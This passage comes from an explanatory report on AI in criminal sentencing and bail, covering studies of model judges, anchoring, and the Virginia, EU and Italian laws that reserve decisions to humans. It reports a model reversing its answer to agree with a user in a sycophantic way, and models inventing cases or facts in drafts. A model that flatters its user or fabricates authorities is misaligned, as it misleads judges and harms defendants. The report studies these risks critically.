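| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 73% | 18% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 72% | 17% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | November 2025 (February 2026) | 67% | 11% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning | August 2025 | 90% | 16% | 92% |
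| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | August 2025 | 63% | 58% | 72% |

GPT-5 nano changed its decision in more than half of the cases when the two sides swapped places. Its win rates alone make it look like the most independent judge in the table, but it seems to have been hard to persuade mainly because it could not tell good arguments from bad ones. A court that tested models only for persuadability might therefore have chosen the worst one.

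The larger models did better, but hardly well enough to decide cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 97% of the time when it saw only the facts, but switching the order of the prosecution's and defence's arguments could change its decision in about one case in six. No legal principle makes the order of two written arguments relevant. The easiest way to check consistency is to repeat a test with identical wording, which would not have revealed this problem.

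Being persuaded by the better argument is not a fault in itself because, as Suttle and Lillis point out, a judge who cannot be persuaded has not given the parties a fair hearing. The advocates' success also seems to have depended partly on legal substance. When the same model argued against itself, the version that had the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight comparisons, although the advantage was small. Good lawyers sway human judges too, and the study does not show that human judges are harder to sway than these models.

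Still, the effect would matter in a criminal court where the two sides have unequal help. If a prosecutor wrote submissions with a strong model and Leah, who had no lawyer, used an old free one, she could lose because her model was weaker.

In a separate test in the same experiment, the models first decided a case on the facts and then received an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the opposite answer in 11% of trials when it saw the argument in a new conversation, but in 55% when the conversation included its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 did not show the same pattern, and its rates were 17% and 11% respectively. The researchers attribute Claude's reversals to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A judge who uses a model as a second opinion and objects to its draft may therefore get a revised draft that agrees with her, and mistake this for confirmation.

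These models are at least several months old, and newer ones may be more consistent. The cases were also deliberately difficult, so the figures would probably be lower for a routine theft. More importantly, the test concerned points of law on appeal, not sentences. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of bias and persuasion in simulated jurors, observes that arguments to a jury often appeal to common sense and emotion. Speeches asking a judge for leniency often do too. A proper sentencing test would keep the offence and offender the same and change only the eloquence of the speech. It would also need to include real mitigating facts, because a model that ignored them would give consistent but wrong sentences.

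### Invented facts and authorities

Language models also sometimes cite cases that do not exist or misstate those that do. According to CalMatters, the researcher Damien Charlotin has documented hundreds of mistakes that lawyers, judges and people representing themselves made when using AI, including nearly 90 cases in California courts since August 2024. Prosecutors in one California county made AI-related errors in four cases.

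A count like this cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents were accurate. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that specialised legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Newer versions may well do better. Software can check whether a cited case exists, but it is harder to check whether the case supports the point.

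In reasons for a sentence, invented facts are more dangerous than invented cases, which can be checked in a legal database. If a draft says that Leah previously failed to complete drug treatment when she has never been offered any, only someone who knows her file can catch the mistake.

Human review has already failed in two American courts. In 2025 federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew decisions that contained serious errors. They told a Senate inquiry that a law clerk had used Perplexity in one case and an intern had used ChatGPT in the other, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Both were civil cases, and the losing side's lawyers noticed the errors. Many defendants in minor criminal cases have no lawyer to read the reasons.

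### Whether a draft anchors the judge

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or view one encounters. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack demonstrated it with German legal professionals in 2006. The participants read about a shoplifter and then threw dice to determine how many months in prison the prosecutor would demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to total three or nine. On average, participants chose a sentence of about five months after throwing a three and about eight months after throwing a nine. They knew the number came from dice, and legal experience did not protect them from the effect.

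If a dice roll can move a sentence by three months, a well-written draft ending in "nine months" could surely do so too. The experiment does not show how strong the effect would be in a real court, where a judge has heard the defendant and may have discussed the case with colleagues. Judges' modest response to risk scores is also some reason not to assume that they adopt whatever they see.

A draft can also change opinions without containing a number. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their texts leaned towards the side it favoured, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but the finding is about the people who used it, and a more fluent assistant would probably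 influence them at least as much. However, few of the participants probably held their views as firmly as a judge does after a trial.

Neither experiment gave a judge an AI-drafted judgment. The evidence makes anchoring likely, particularly for tentative decisions like those described in Los Angeles, but does not measure the effect.

Judges already edit other people's drafts, as supporters of AI drafting can fairly point out. American law clerks and research attorneys write them, and in the Netherlands a court lawyer often drafts the judgment. Those drafts can anchor a judge too. But a Dutch court lawyer normally attends the judges' private discussion and can explain where each sentence of the draft came from. In addition, a clerk with unusual views about shoplifting affects only a few judges, while the same slant in a widely used model could affect every court in the state.

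### Drafting after the decision

Anchoring on the sentence should not be a problem if the judges decide the sentence before they ask for a draft, as the Rotterdam judges seem to have done. If they have already agreed on six months and keep to it, the model's draft cannot move them towards nine. This is an advantage over a tool that writes tentative rulings, and it adds almost no work for the court.

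But judges sometimes change their minds while writing. American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when the reasons turn out not to support the result. Suppose the magistrates have agreed to send Leah to prison because community treatment would be pointless. One of them starts writing the reasons and the only evidence she finds is the three months in which Leah stayed off heroin. The magistrate might then ask her colleagues to reconsider. A language model would have written the paragraph without difficulty. Each advocate model in Suttle and Lillis's experiment produced ten arguments for each side of every appeal, so a model's ability to justify a result is not evidence that the result is right.

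The draft may also contain reasons that the judges never had. Beekhof and De Kluiver (2026), two lawyers at a Dutch district court writing in a personal capacity, stress that a language model works by statistical prediction and only simulates understanding. A model given a theft and a six-month sentence might add that shoplifting is common in the area, because courts often write that. The magistrates might leave the remark in because it sounds reasonable. Leah's lawyer would then base the appeal on local crime figures, which had played no part in the decision, and would not challenge the magistrates' real doubt about treatment.

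As with risk scores, judges could prevent much of this by writing down the sentence and their main reasons before opening the software. The model could then improve the structure and language, and the judges could delete any reason not in their note. But they would already have done most of the thinking that writing requires, so the model would save them less time.

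## Laws in Virginia, the European Union and Italy that reserve decisions to humans

In January 2025 Cliff Hayes, a Democratic member of Virginia's House of Delegates, proposed a bill on software recommendations about pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole. The original version, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), would have required a "qualified human decision maker" to approve each recommendation before anyone used it, and to record the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it. The law that Virginia passed three months later covers more decisions but doesn't require a record.

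The European Union and Italy have also passed laws that reserve decisions for humans. None of these laws makes the distinction between intermediate decisions and the final sentence that many supporters of AI would make.

### Virginia's statute phrase by phrase

Section 19.2-11.14 of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), begins by defining such a tool as "any machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. The definition includes both a language model that suggests a sentence and a tool that simply adds up points, like the Public Safety Assessment. It may also include the points worksheet that Virginia introduced in 2002, since scoring rules on paper are an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The Dutch argument over whether OxRec is AI or only statistics would matter much less in Virginia.

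The statute then requires the judicial officer "or other person charged with making such decision" to make all decisions related to detention or release before trial, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. A prosecutor must therefore decide whether to charge Leah, and a magistrate or judge must decide whether to release her, just as a human must decide her sentence.

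In January 2025 a House committee of the Virginia General Assembly approved an earlier draft that reserved decisions on release, prosecution and probation to humans but left out sentencing, perhaps by oversight. That was close to the opposite of what supporters of AI propose. A Senate committee added sentencing in February.

The words "related to" could extend the list further. Setting a hearing date for a defendant in custody may be a decision related to detention. If so, software could suggest the date but a person would have to set it.

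The duty to have a person decide also does not mention AI. Taken literally, it would rule out automatic convictions like those in the English legislation, even though a fixed fine involves no prediction. A court could read the duty more narrowly, because the section's title refers to AI tools. Virginia already lets people plead guilty to many traffic infractions and some petty offences by prepaying a set amount, without seeing a judge, and nothing suggests that legislators meant to end this.

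The last sentence of Virginia's statute makes the use of a recommendation or prediction "subject to any challenge or objection permitted by law", which gives defendants no new right. If Virginia's courts followed the *Loomis* ruling, a defendant could correct the facts behind a secret score but could not demand the formula. The statute also does not require anyone to tell a defendant that software was used, and it sets no consequence for breaking its rules.

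### From "sole basis" to "involvement"

The bill that both houses first passed would have barred anyone from making a decision "solely on the basis of" software's recommendation or prediction, according to the Senate committee's text in the records of the Virginia General Assembly. Governor Glenn Youngkin sent the bill back in March 2025 with new wording, and both chambers accepted it on 2 April with no votes against, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1642* (2025). The statute now forbids decisions "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

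*Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), by the legislature's staff at the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, describes the new phrase as clarifying. The National Court Reporters Association had lobbied for human oversight, according to *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) in its own magazine, The JCR. The association's members transcribe court proceedings, so they have a commercial interest in limiting automation.

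The change in wording may have weakened the law. Suppose a magistrate in Richmond has 40 people to deal with one morning, and a program has marked Leah "detain". He opens her file and confirms the mark within ten seconds. Her lawyer could have argued under the earlier wording that the mark was his only reason, but under the enacted wording the prosecutor can reply that a human was involved.

Leah's lawyer would do better to rely on the requirement that the magistrate make the decision, and argue that confirming a program's decision is not making one. That argument is good, but it would make the sentence about involvement redundant, and courts usually assume that a legislature meant every sentence to have an effect.

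But the earlier test would have been easy to satisfy. The magistrate could have named one other reason, such as Leah's missed court date, even though the score already counted it. Without the written record in Hayes's first draft, nobody could have shown that the magistrate thought of this reason only afterwards. Hayes told Virginia's public radio that he wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on AI (Pope (2025), in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*). A magistrate who follows every score relies on it too much, even though he is involved in the decision.

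European data-protection authorities described human involvement more precisely in their 2018 guidance on automated decisions. Under that guidance, a token gesture does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A Virginia court could borrow this test. The magistrate with the ten-second review would fail it because he looked only at the program's mark.

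Virginia's law also has a drawback for defendants, because it applies to release as well as detention. Software could not release low-risk people accused of minor offences on its own, although the evidence for automation before trial is strongest for that use. A court could perhaps avoid this restriction as Kentucky did, by having staff release people under standing rules. Those staff would be involved in the decision, but if they had no discretion, it is hard to see what they would add.

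### What the EU AI Act regulates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by their intended use. Annex III lists uses that count as "high-risk". Systems with these uses are lawful, but their providers and users have duties on matters such as data quality, testing, documentation and human oversight.

Two areas in Annex III concern criminal cases. The law enforcement area includes systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, or profile people during an investigation or prosecution. The justice area includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. A program that helps a judge decide Leah's bail falls within the justice area for the same reason as one that helps decide her sentence.

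The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The guidelines are a consultation draft and do not bind courts, but on this point they closely follow the structure of the Act.

Recital 61 of the EU AI Act gives the reasons for regulating AI in courts, including the risks of bias, error and opacity. It states that AI may support judges but that the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity. Supporters of letting AI take decisions before the sentence might cite the word "final", although a ruling on bail is also the final decision on bail. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they cannot create a prohibition by themselves. No article of the Act expressly forbids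 a court to automate a judgment.

The recital excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, from the high-risk category. The Act also exempts a system on the Annex III list if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
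- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The draft guidelines interpret these exemptions narrowly. A program that files Leah's documents performs a procedural task, but one that ranks them by usefulness does not. A program that gives a judge general references to the law may be preparatory, but the European Commission does not consider "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" preparatory. The Malaysian sentencing software would therefore be high-risk in Europe. Chinese software that warns a judge about an unusual sentence is more likely to be exempt if the judge has finished her assessment and the software does not propose a new sentence.

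Drafting is harder to classify. The European Commission's help pages for the Act classify a system as high-risk if it analyses a case and then drafts all or part of a judgment. If judges have already written their reasons and a model only improves the language, the exemption for completed human work should apply. The Rotterdam trial falls between these two cases, because the judges seem to have decided the sentence first, but the model then wrote new text.

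The exemptions do not apply to any system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as how they are likely to behave. Risk scores do this, so a company cannot exempt its reoffending score by calling it preparatory. Nor can it exempt the score by splitting it into harmless-looking modules, because the draft guidelines assess connected systems as a whole. But the provider makes the first assessment of whether its own system is exempt, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it is.

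Some scores may be illegal. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts. It is unclear how the ban applies to a tool like Durham's, which relied mostly on previous offending but also used age and postcode. The tool forecast future crimes, so the exception for assessing involvement in a crime fits it poorly.

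Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to trust the output too much, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Dutch probation service's podcast, which compared staff judgement without OxRec to a coin toss, would have been hard to reconcile with that duty. But because Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, a trained judge who could override a score and never does might still comply.

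These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The duties apply to a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A probation service that introduces a risk score in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties applied.

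### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, an older data-protection law, covers police, prosecutors and courts when they handle personal data in criminal matters. Article 11 bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention from the body responsible for the data.

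Article 11 lets a legislature authorise automated decisions that Virginia prohibits. For example, a parliament could allow software to impose small fines if the people fined could ask for a person to intervene. The article alone would even allow a parliament to authorise automatic detention, but human-rights law would not. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as Leah's heroin use, need suitable additional protection, and profiling that discriminates on the basis of such data is illegal.

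The article also mainly concerns decisions that harm someone. If software released Leah without a judge's involvement, the legal effect would hardly be adverse. The directive is therefore more permissive than Virginia's statute toward a system that can only add people to a list for release or treatment.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which arises because a human usually handles the file at some point. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a person the judgment calls OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, because it regarded the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had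 made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused applicants with a low score. The judges in Luxembourg were also concerned about a gap in protection, much like the one Eric Loomis faced in Wisconsin. If only the refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would not have to give one.

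The ruling concerned consumer credit and a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 11 has similar wording, so a court could apply the same reasoning to a criminal risk score, but it would not have to. A judge who hears a defendant in person also has far more to consider than a bank employee who looks at a credit score.

If the reasoning does apply, the result depends on how people actually use a score, which a court cannot learn from the written rules. In Dane County, commissioners' decisions usually matched the Public Safety Assessment when they saw it, but matched it almost as often when they had not, so it would be odd to treat the score as the real decision there. A court would need this sort of comparison, since a high rate of agreement alone proves very little about reliance.

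Durham is a clearer case. Its rule that only suspects who scored moderate could join Checkpoint looks very like the German banks' refusals.

### Italy's reservation for magistrates

Italy's general law on AI, Law 132 of September 2025, also limits how courts and prosecutors can use AI. Article 15 always reserves decisions about interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures to the *magistrato*, who can be a judge or a public prosecutor. The article therefore covers charges and detention as well as the sentence. Like Virginia's law, it clearly reserves more than the final sentence to humans.

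Italy's Article 15 is more specific than Virginia's statute about which parts of a decision are reserved to the judge. A judge in Virginia might argue that she made the decision even though software had assessed the evidence for her, but that argument would fail in Italy because Article 15 also reserves the assessment of evidence to the judge. The article does not explain how anyone would know that a judge had assessed the evidence herself.

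Italy's Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI for organising court services, simplifying judicial work and doing ancillary administrative tasks. "Simplifying judicial work" could be read broadly, and might well include using a model to draft reasons after the judge has decided. It is doubtful that a risk score would qualify, partly because Italian criminal procedure already forbids expert reports on a defendant's character or tendency to offend, except for carrying out a sentence or a security measure. Allowing software to make an assessment that is forbidden to a psychologist would seem inconsistent with that rule.

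### The claim to a human judge

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued for a right to a human judge in a 2025 report to the General Assembly. Special rapporteurs are independent experts, and their reports do not bind states. If human-rights law included this right, an ordinary statute could not easily remove it.

The most obvious legal basis for reserving decisions to humans is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees a hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal". The treaty does not state that the tribunal must be human, presumably because its drafters in the 1960s did not imagine an alternative. Independence and impartiality are arguably qualities of a person who could have given in to pressure or prejudice but did not. Independence also has a practical side, because a court that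 cannot inspect or change its software depends on the company or ministry that controls it.

The American law professor Aziz Huq argued against a general right to a human decision in a 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*. He thinks people would often gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. His argument is persuasive where a tool's accuracy can be measured and humans decide poorly, but less so for sentencing, where there is no later outcome to calibrate the tool against.

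A right to a human judge would be strongest for detention. The same treaty requires the authorities to bring anyone arrested on a criminal charge promptly before a judge or another officer with judicial power, and the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule. Both rules apply long before sentencing. The right would help least with diversion, because when a program leaves Leah off the list for treatment, no tribunal is deciding anything about her yet, and she could not use the right to ask for a human judge.

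### Four tools under the four laws

The table compares four tools. The first imposes a fixed fine after an online guilty plea, and the second chooses which suspects an officer may consider for treatment. The third gives a judge a risk score for a decision on detention. The fourth drafts a sentence with reasons, and the judge can edit the draft before signing it.

| Tool | Virginia | EU AI Act | Law Enforcement Directive | Italy's Article 15 |
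|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fine | Apparently unlawful for a crime | Probably does not apply | Lawful if a statute authorises it with safeguards | Probably does not apply |
| Selection for treatment | Unclear for people left off the list | High-risk, possibly banned | Refusals probably need a statute with safeguards | Reserved if a judge or prosecutor decides, otherwise unclear |
| Detention score | Lawful as advice | High-risk, possibly banned | Depends on how strongly the judge relies on it | The judge must decide, and using the score is doubtful |
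| Drafted sentence | Lawful if the judge really decides | High-risk | No authorising statute needed if the judge considers the case | The judge must decide, and the draft must not replace her assessment |

The automatic fine is the most fully automated of the four, but both laws written specifically about AI probably do not cover it. The AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and Italy's law uses the same definition of AI. Other Italian law would still allow only a judge to impose a criminal penalty. Virginia's statute applies because its main duty does not depend on what kind of software a court uses. These results could change if a state treats the penalty as administrative, as Germany did in *Öztürk*. Virginia, for example, does not class traffic infractions as crimes, so an automatic fine for one may fall outside a statute about "criminal offenders".

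When a program selects people for treatment, there may be no decision about the people it leaves out. If it omits Leah, the police could say that no one refused her anything. The Virginia statute's wording does not settle whether an omission counts as a refusal, but legislators evidently wanted a human to decide about prosecution and rehabilitation, and a court that took this purpose seriously would treat the omission as a refusal. In Italy, Article 15 would protect Leah if a judge or prosecutor chose who got treatment. If the police or a health service chose, another article of the same law would apply, under which a public official remains solely responsible for decisions made with AI.

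The Public Safety Assessment, which produces the detention score, is a short sum with fixed weights, so lawyers could dispute whether it is an AI system under European law. A machine-learning score certainly would be. A court could therefore avoid the duties that the law attaches to high-risk AI systems by choosing the simpler tool, which might suit defendants because they can check its arithmetic.

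All four laws allow some form of AI-drafted sentence, although the drafting tool is the one closest to the final sentence. Whether a particular use is lawful depends on what the judge does with the draft, which she does in private. Virginia's right to object may not apply, because a paragraph of reasons is not obviously a "recommendation or prediction". Of the four, only the AI Act expressly requires people to be told that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them. From December 2027, a European court that introduced such a tool would have to tell Leah, and her lawyer could then ask which of the reasons were the judge's own.

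## Proposals for dividing the work between judges and AI

The laws in Virginia, the European Union and Italy require a human to decide, but leave courts to work out how much software may do first. Sir Robert Buckland, the former Lord Chancellor, sets out a plan for England and Wales in *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System* (2025) that would let AI decide some minor cases without a judge. He assumes AI will match human abilities in general within a decade.

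### Buckland's four tiers and six rules

Legal professionals, assisted by AI, would place each case in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Who decides | Buckland's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A human | Serious crime, constitutional challenges, cases involving children or people with mental health problems |
| 1 | A human, after AI has helped with research and analysis | Moderate criminal offences, larger civil claims, employment disputes |
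| 2 | AI, overseen by a human | Minor traffic cases, small claims |
| 3 | AI alone | Uncontested parking fines, automatic statutory penalties |

Owen's fare case would probably go into Tier 3. Leah's shoplifting case would go into Tier 1, or Tier 0 if her addiction made her count as vulnerable. Each case is assigned to a tier as a whole, so Leah's bail hearing would be handled the same way as her sentencing. If software could not fine her, it could not jail her before trial either. But if a lawyer had to read Owen's papers before assigning his case to Tier 3, that would take up much of the time automation is meant to save, so in practice the offence alone would probably determine the tier.

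Buckland adds six rules for any AI that decides cases or helps to decide them:

- "algorithmic humility": the software must pass to a human any case outside its competence;
- opt-in consent: at first, only defendants who choose AI get it, after hearing about its benefits and limits;
- contextual sensitivity: the software must flag patterns across cases, such as a jump in speeding tickets at one spot, which may mean a faulty camera;
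- continuous human oversight: people audit the decisions, review a random sample even when nobody appeals, and hear the appeals;
- ethical transparency: the system must explain its decisions in language that a defendant can follow;
- adaptive learning: the system may improve with feedback, but legal experts must approve any significant change.

The rule on patterns is the most original, and it uses an advantage of software. A program could link one letter about a broken ticket machine to 40 other passengers' complaints about the same machine, which a magistrate reading only that letter couldn't know about. The rule would have helped Owen, provided the form gave passengers somewhere to mention the machine.

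Consent is a weaker protection. Buckland requires it only "in the initial stages", so AI could later become compulsory. Even a voluntary choice is not very free if defendants wait months for a human hearing but can get a decision from the software the same day. Buckland also hopes to improve the system by comparing AI-decided cases with human-decided ones, but people who choose AI may have simpler cases or less to say in their defence. A fair comparison would randomly assign defendants who had agreed to accept either method.

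Buckland's proposed right of appeal is more generous than the one in the 2022 Act, which began as a bill while he was Lord Chancellor. Under his plan, a defendant could take the decision to a human judge simply because they were dissatisfied with it, whereas under the Act Owen must persuade magistrates that his conviction is unjust. Neither right helps people who don't realise they had a defence. Of Buckland's safeguards, only the random sample could lead to a review of their cases when neither they nor the software had raised a problem.

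Buckland's aim of transparency conflicts with his aim of stopping lawyers from exploiting what they know about the system. He suggests changing its weights regularly and adding small random variations to its explanations. Changing the weights could give two people with the same record different recommendations a few months apart. Varying the explanations would give a defendant a slightly false account of why she was going to prison, which seems a serious drawback even if it makes the system harder to game.

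His sample explanation also shows that a fluent account can confuse. The defendant had pleaded guilty to possessing five grams of cocaine with intent to supply. The explanation begins with a recommended "24-month suspended sentence" and ends with a sentence of ten months, suspended for two years. The ten months is correctly calculated as 15 months less a third for the guilty plea. But a defendant could easily take the opening words to mean that he would face two years in prison if he offended again.

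### Could software set routine sentences?

Buckland asks whether courts could "fully automate the sentence outcomes" in routine cases by having software apply precedent and sentencing guidelines. This would go further than the fixed fines in the 2022 Act, because software would work out a sentence for each offender.

For a driver caught at 38 miles an hour in a 30 zone, the English guideline sets a starting fine of half the driver's weekly income. A driver who earns £480 a week would have a starting fine of £240 and pay £160 after a third off for an early guilty plea. Software could do this calculation reliably, and the driver could check it. But the guideline also lets the court go as low as a quarter of weekly income or as high as three-quarters, depending on the circumstances. To automate that choice, officials would have to write a rule for every circumstance or let the software judge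 which ones matter.

In an earlier paper, *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland suggested that a trained clerk or an algorithm might handle thousands of formulaic matters. He contrasted them with the biblical judgment of Solomon, who offered to cut a child in two and identified the real mother from her reaction. The decisive evidence emerged only because Solomon provoked it. Few traffic cases require such a test, but some depend on a fact that nobody has yet asked about.

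### The driver who took his wife to hospital

Buckland illustrates algorithmic humility with a fictional Mr Johnson, who faces an automatic driving ban for drink-driving. English law can let a court spare a driver the ban if there was a "special reason" for the offence. Johnson argues that there was one, because his wife was dangerously ill and he was rushing her to a hospital very close by. Buckland says the AI should send the case to a human if Johnson's statement contains words such as "emergency" or "hospital".

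A human should certainly decide Mr Johnson's case, whatever words he uses, because he is contesting the ban and drink-driving can lead to prison. English courts ask whether a sober, reasonable and responsible friend would have advised the driver to set off, which depends on how much he had drunk, how far he had to go and whether an ambulance could have come in time.

People who don't contest anything need the rule most. Suppose a man admits speeding and writes only that his wife "had gone blue and couldn't breathe". A keyword search would miss him, but it would flag a nurse who was speeding home from her shift at the hospital. A good language model would probably handle both correctly. Neither method could help a man who wrote nothing because he assumed that no excuse would count, and Owen would be in the same position.

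Suppose, hypothetically, that software handles 100,000 cases a year and 1,000 of the defendants mention something that ought to change the result. If the software flags 90% of those cases for magistrates, and 5% of the rest by mistake, magistrates would read 5,850 cases, 900 of which needed their attention. They would not have to read the other 94% or so, but 100 people would get the wrong result.

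Buckland's random sample would hardly reveal this. If magistrates checked one in every hundred unflagged cases, they would read about 940 and could expect to find one of the 100 mistakes, so they might reasonably conclude that the system was working.

A better test would use old cases in which magistrates accepted an unusual excuse. The court could reword the defendants' statements, mix them with the ordinary incoming statements and count how many the software flagged. Defendants who mention nothing would still need to be asked directly about the known defences, as Owen did.

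### Horizon and the trust that courts place in software

Buckland takes his main warning from the Post Office convictions. Post Office branches used an accounting system called Horizon, developed in the late 1990s by a company now owned by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, but the Post Office insisted that the system was sound, and hundreds of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting. In 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions by statute, which was unprecedented.

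Buckland points out that for years the criminal courts accepted computer output without further verification. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster therefore had to find a fault in a system that only the Post Office and its supplier could inspect. Buckland also blames failures in the prosecutor's duty to disclose material that might help the defence.

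In the Horizon cases, juries or magistrates found some sub-postmasters guilty, others pleaded guilty, and human judges passed the sentences. The safeguard that most supporters of AI in court rely on, a human making the final decision, was in place throughout. It failed because the humans had no independent way to check Horizon's figures and the law required them to assume the figures were right.

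Buckland's conclusion that courts must not "devolve and forget" is true but rather general. A more specific lesson is that whoever relies on software's output should have to prove that the software works. If a court used a program to sort or decide cases, the court, like the Post Office, would have a system to defend and would hold the records needed to expose its faults. A defendant should then be able to get the error logs and test results without first showing that something went wrong.

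### Leveson's narrower plan and the court backlog

Part 2 of Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts, published in February 2026, argues that AI should augment human decisions rather than replace them, and warns against tools that predict what a person will do. Applied as a general rule, this position would allow Buckland's Tier 1 but not AI decisions in Tiers 2 and 3. Automatic convictions might still be allowed, since a table of fixed fines involves neither AI nor prediction.

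Both plans respond to the backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious cases with a jury. According to Buckland, the backlog had passed 70,000 cases by spring 2025, up from about 45,000 before the pandemic. By late 2025 it was close to 80,000. Some victims and witnesses wait several years to give evidence, and their memories fade in the meantime.

Buckland's automated tiers would do little to reduce the Crown Court backlog. Magistrates handle traffic offences and fare evasion, so automating those cases would not free any Crown Court judges. It could help indirectly if the government moves more cases from the Crown Court to magistrates, as Leveson proposed in the first part of his review. But the uses of AI that Leveson favours, such as summarising files and checking evidence, address the backlog more directly, because the time it takes to review digital evidence is one of its main causes.

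The government's early projects fit Leveson's approach better than Buckland's. They include the listing assistant J-AI, which helps schedule hearings, and a program that transcribes probation meetings. Buckland also sent Leveson a list of administrative uses of AI that would not need a new Act of Parliament. One is a "compliance agent" that would read documents as lawyers upload them, spot missed deadlines and alert court staff. Buckland's co-author worked for Palantir, which sells AI systems to governments, so the list partly reflects a supplier's view of what courts should buy.

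Leveson is most wary of predictive tools, even though researchers have tested them for decades and know roughly how often they are wrong. There is much less evidence on how often an AI summary of a criminal file omits something that matters. One argument for his distinction is that a judge can compare a summary with the file but has nothing to compare a prediction with.

Leaving the final sentence to a human judge is a safeguard only if somebody reads the file. In a fraud case with two million messages, the police may use AI to search for anything that helps the defence. If it misses the one message that would clear the defendant, neither the judge nor the defence lawyer will know about it. The search could therefore settle the case, even though nobody would call it a decision.

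### Delegating whole tasks

Some legal scholars reject the assumption that software that assists a judge is safer than software that decides. They point to studies of how people supervise machines, mostly in flying, driving and medicine. People pay less attention when the machine is usually right, and they lose skills when they only watch. They are also bad at spotting mistakes in tasks they do poorly themselves, which tend to be the tasks they most want help with. A judge may therefore end up approving decisions that software has effectively made.

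Some scholars argue that courts should hand AI entire tasks that don't need a judge's skill, such as transcribing hearings or removing names from published judgments. The work is harder to separate when AI summarises evidence, answers questions about the case or drafts the judgment, since the draft can anchor the judge. For these tasks, the scholars want an open choice between the judge and the software, even if that means banning AI from some of them.

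They also argue that human review encourages courts to accept worse software. Suppose a court would let a program act alone only if it got no more than 4 cases in 100 wrong. Because a judge will review the output, the court accepts a program that gets 10 wrong. The judge catches 3 of those mistakes, so although everyone feels safer, 7 defendants in 100 get a wrong result instead of at most 4.

This is a good argument against lowering the standard, but not against assistance. If the court had bought the better program and kept the judge, there would probably have been fewer than four mistakes. Courts could require every tool to meet the standard it would have to meet if nobody checked its output. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, has similarly proposed requiring agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to publish evidence that their human oversight works.

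Evidence from criminal courts also suggests that judges are less passive than the argument assumes, at least with risk scores. Judges in Virginia rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion. Even a separate task can cause harm. Transcription is a very well-defined task, but a wrong transcript of Leah's answer about heroin could still affect her sentence.

The best compromise is to use the software only after the judge has recorded her decision. She can then use it to check whether the sentence exceeds the legal maximum or overlooks time spent in custody. The software can catch a mistake this way without shaping her view of the case. This would not save her much time, which is why it is less popular than using software for drafting.

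### The American task force's questions

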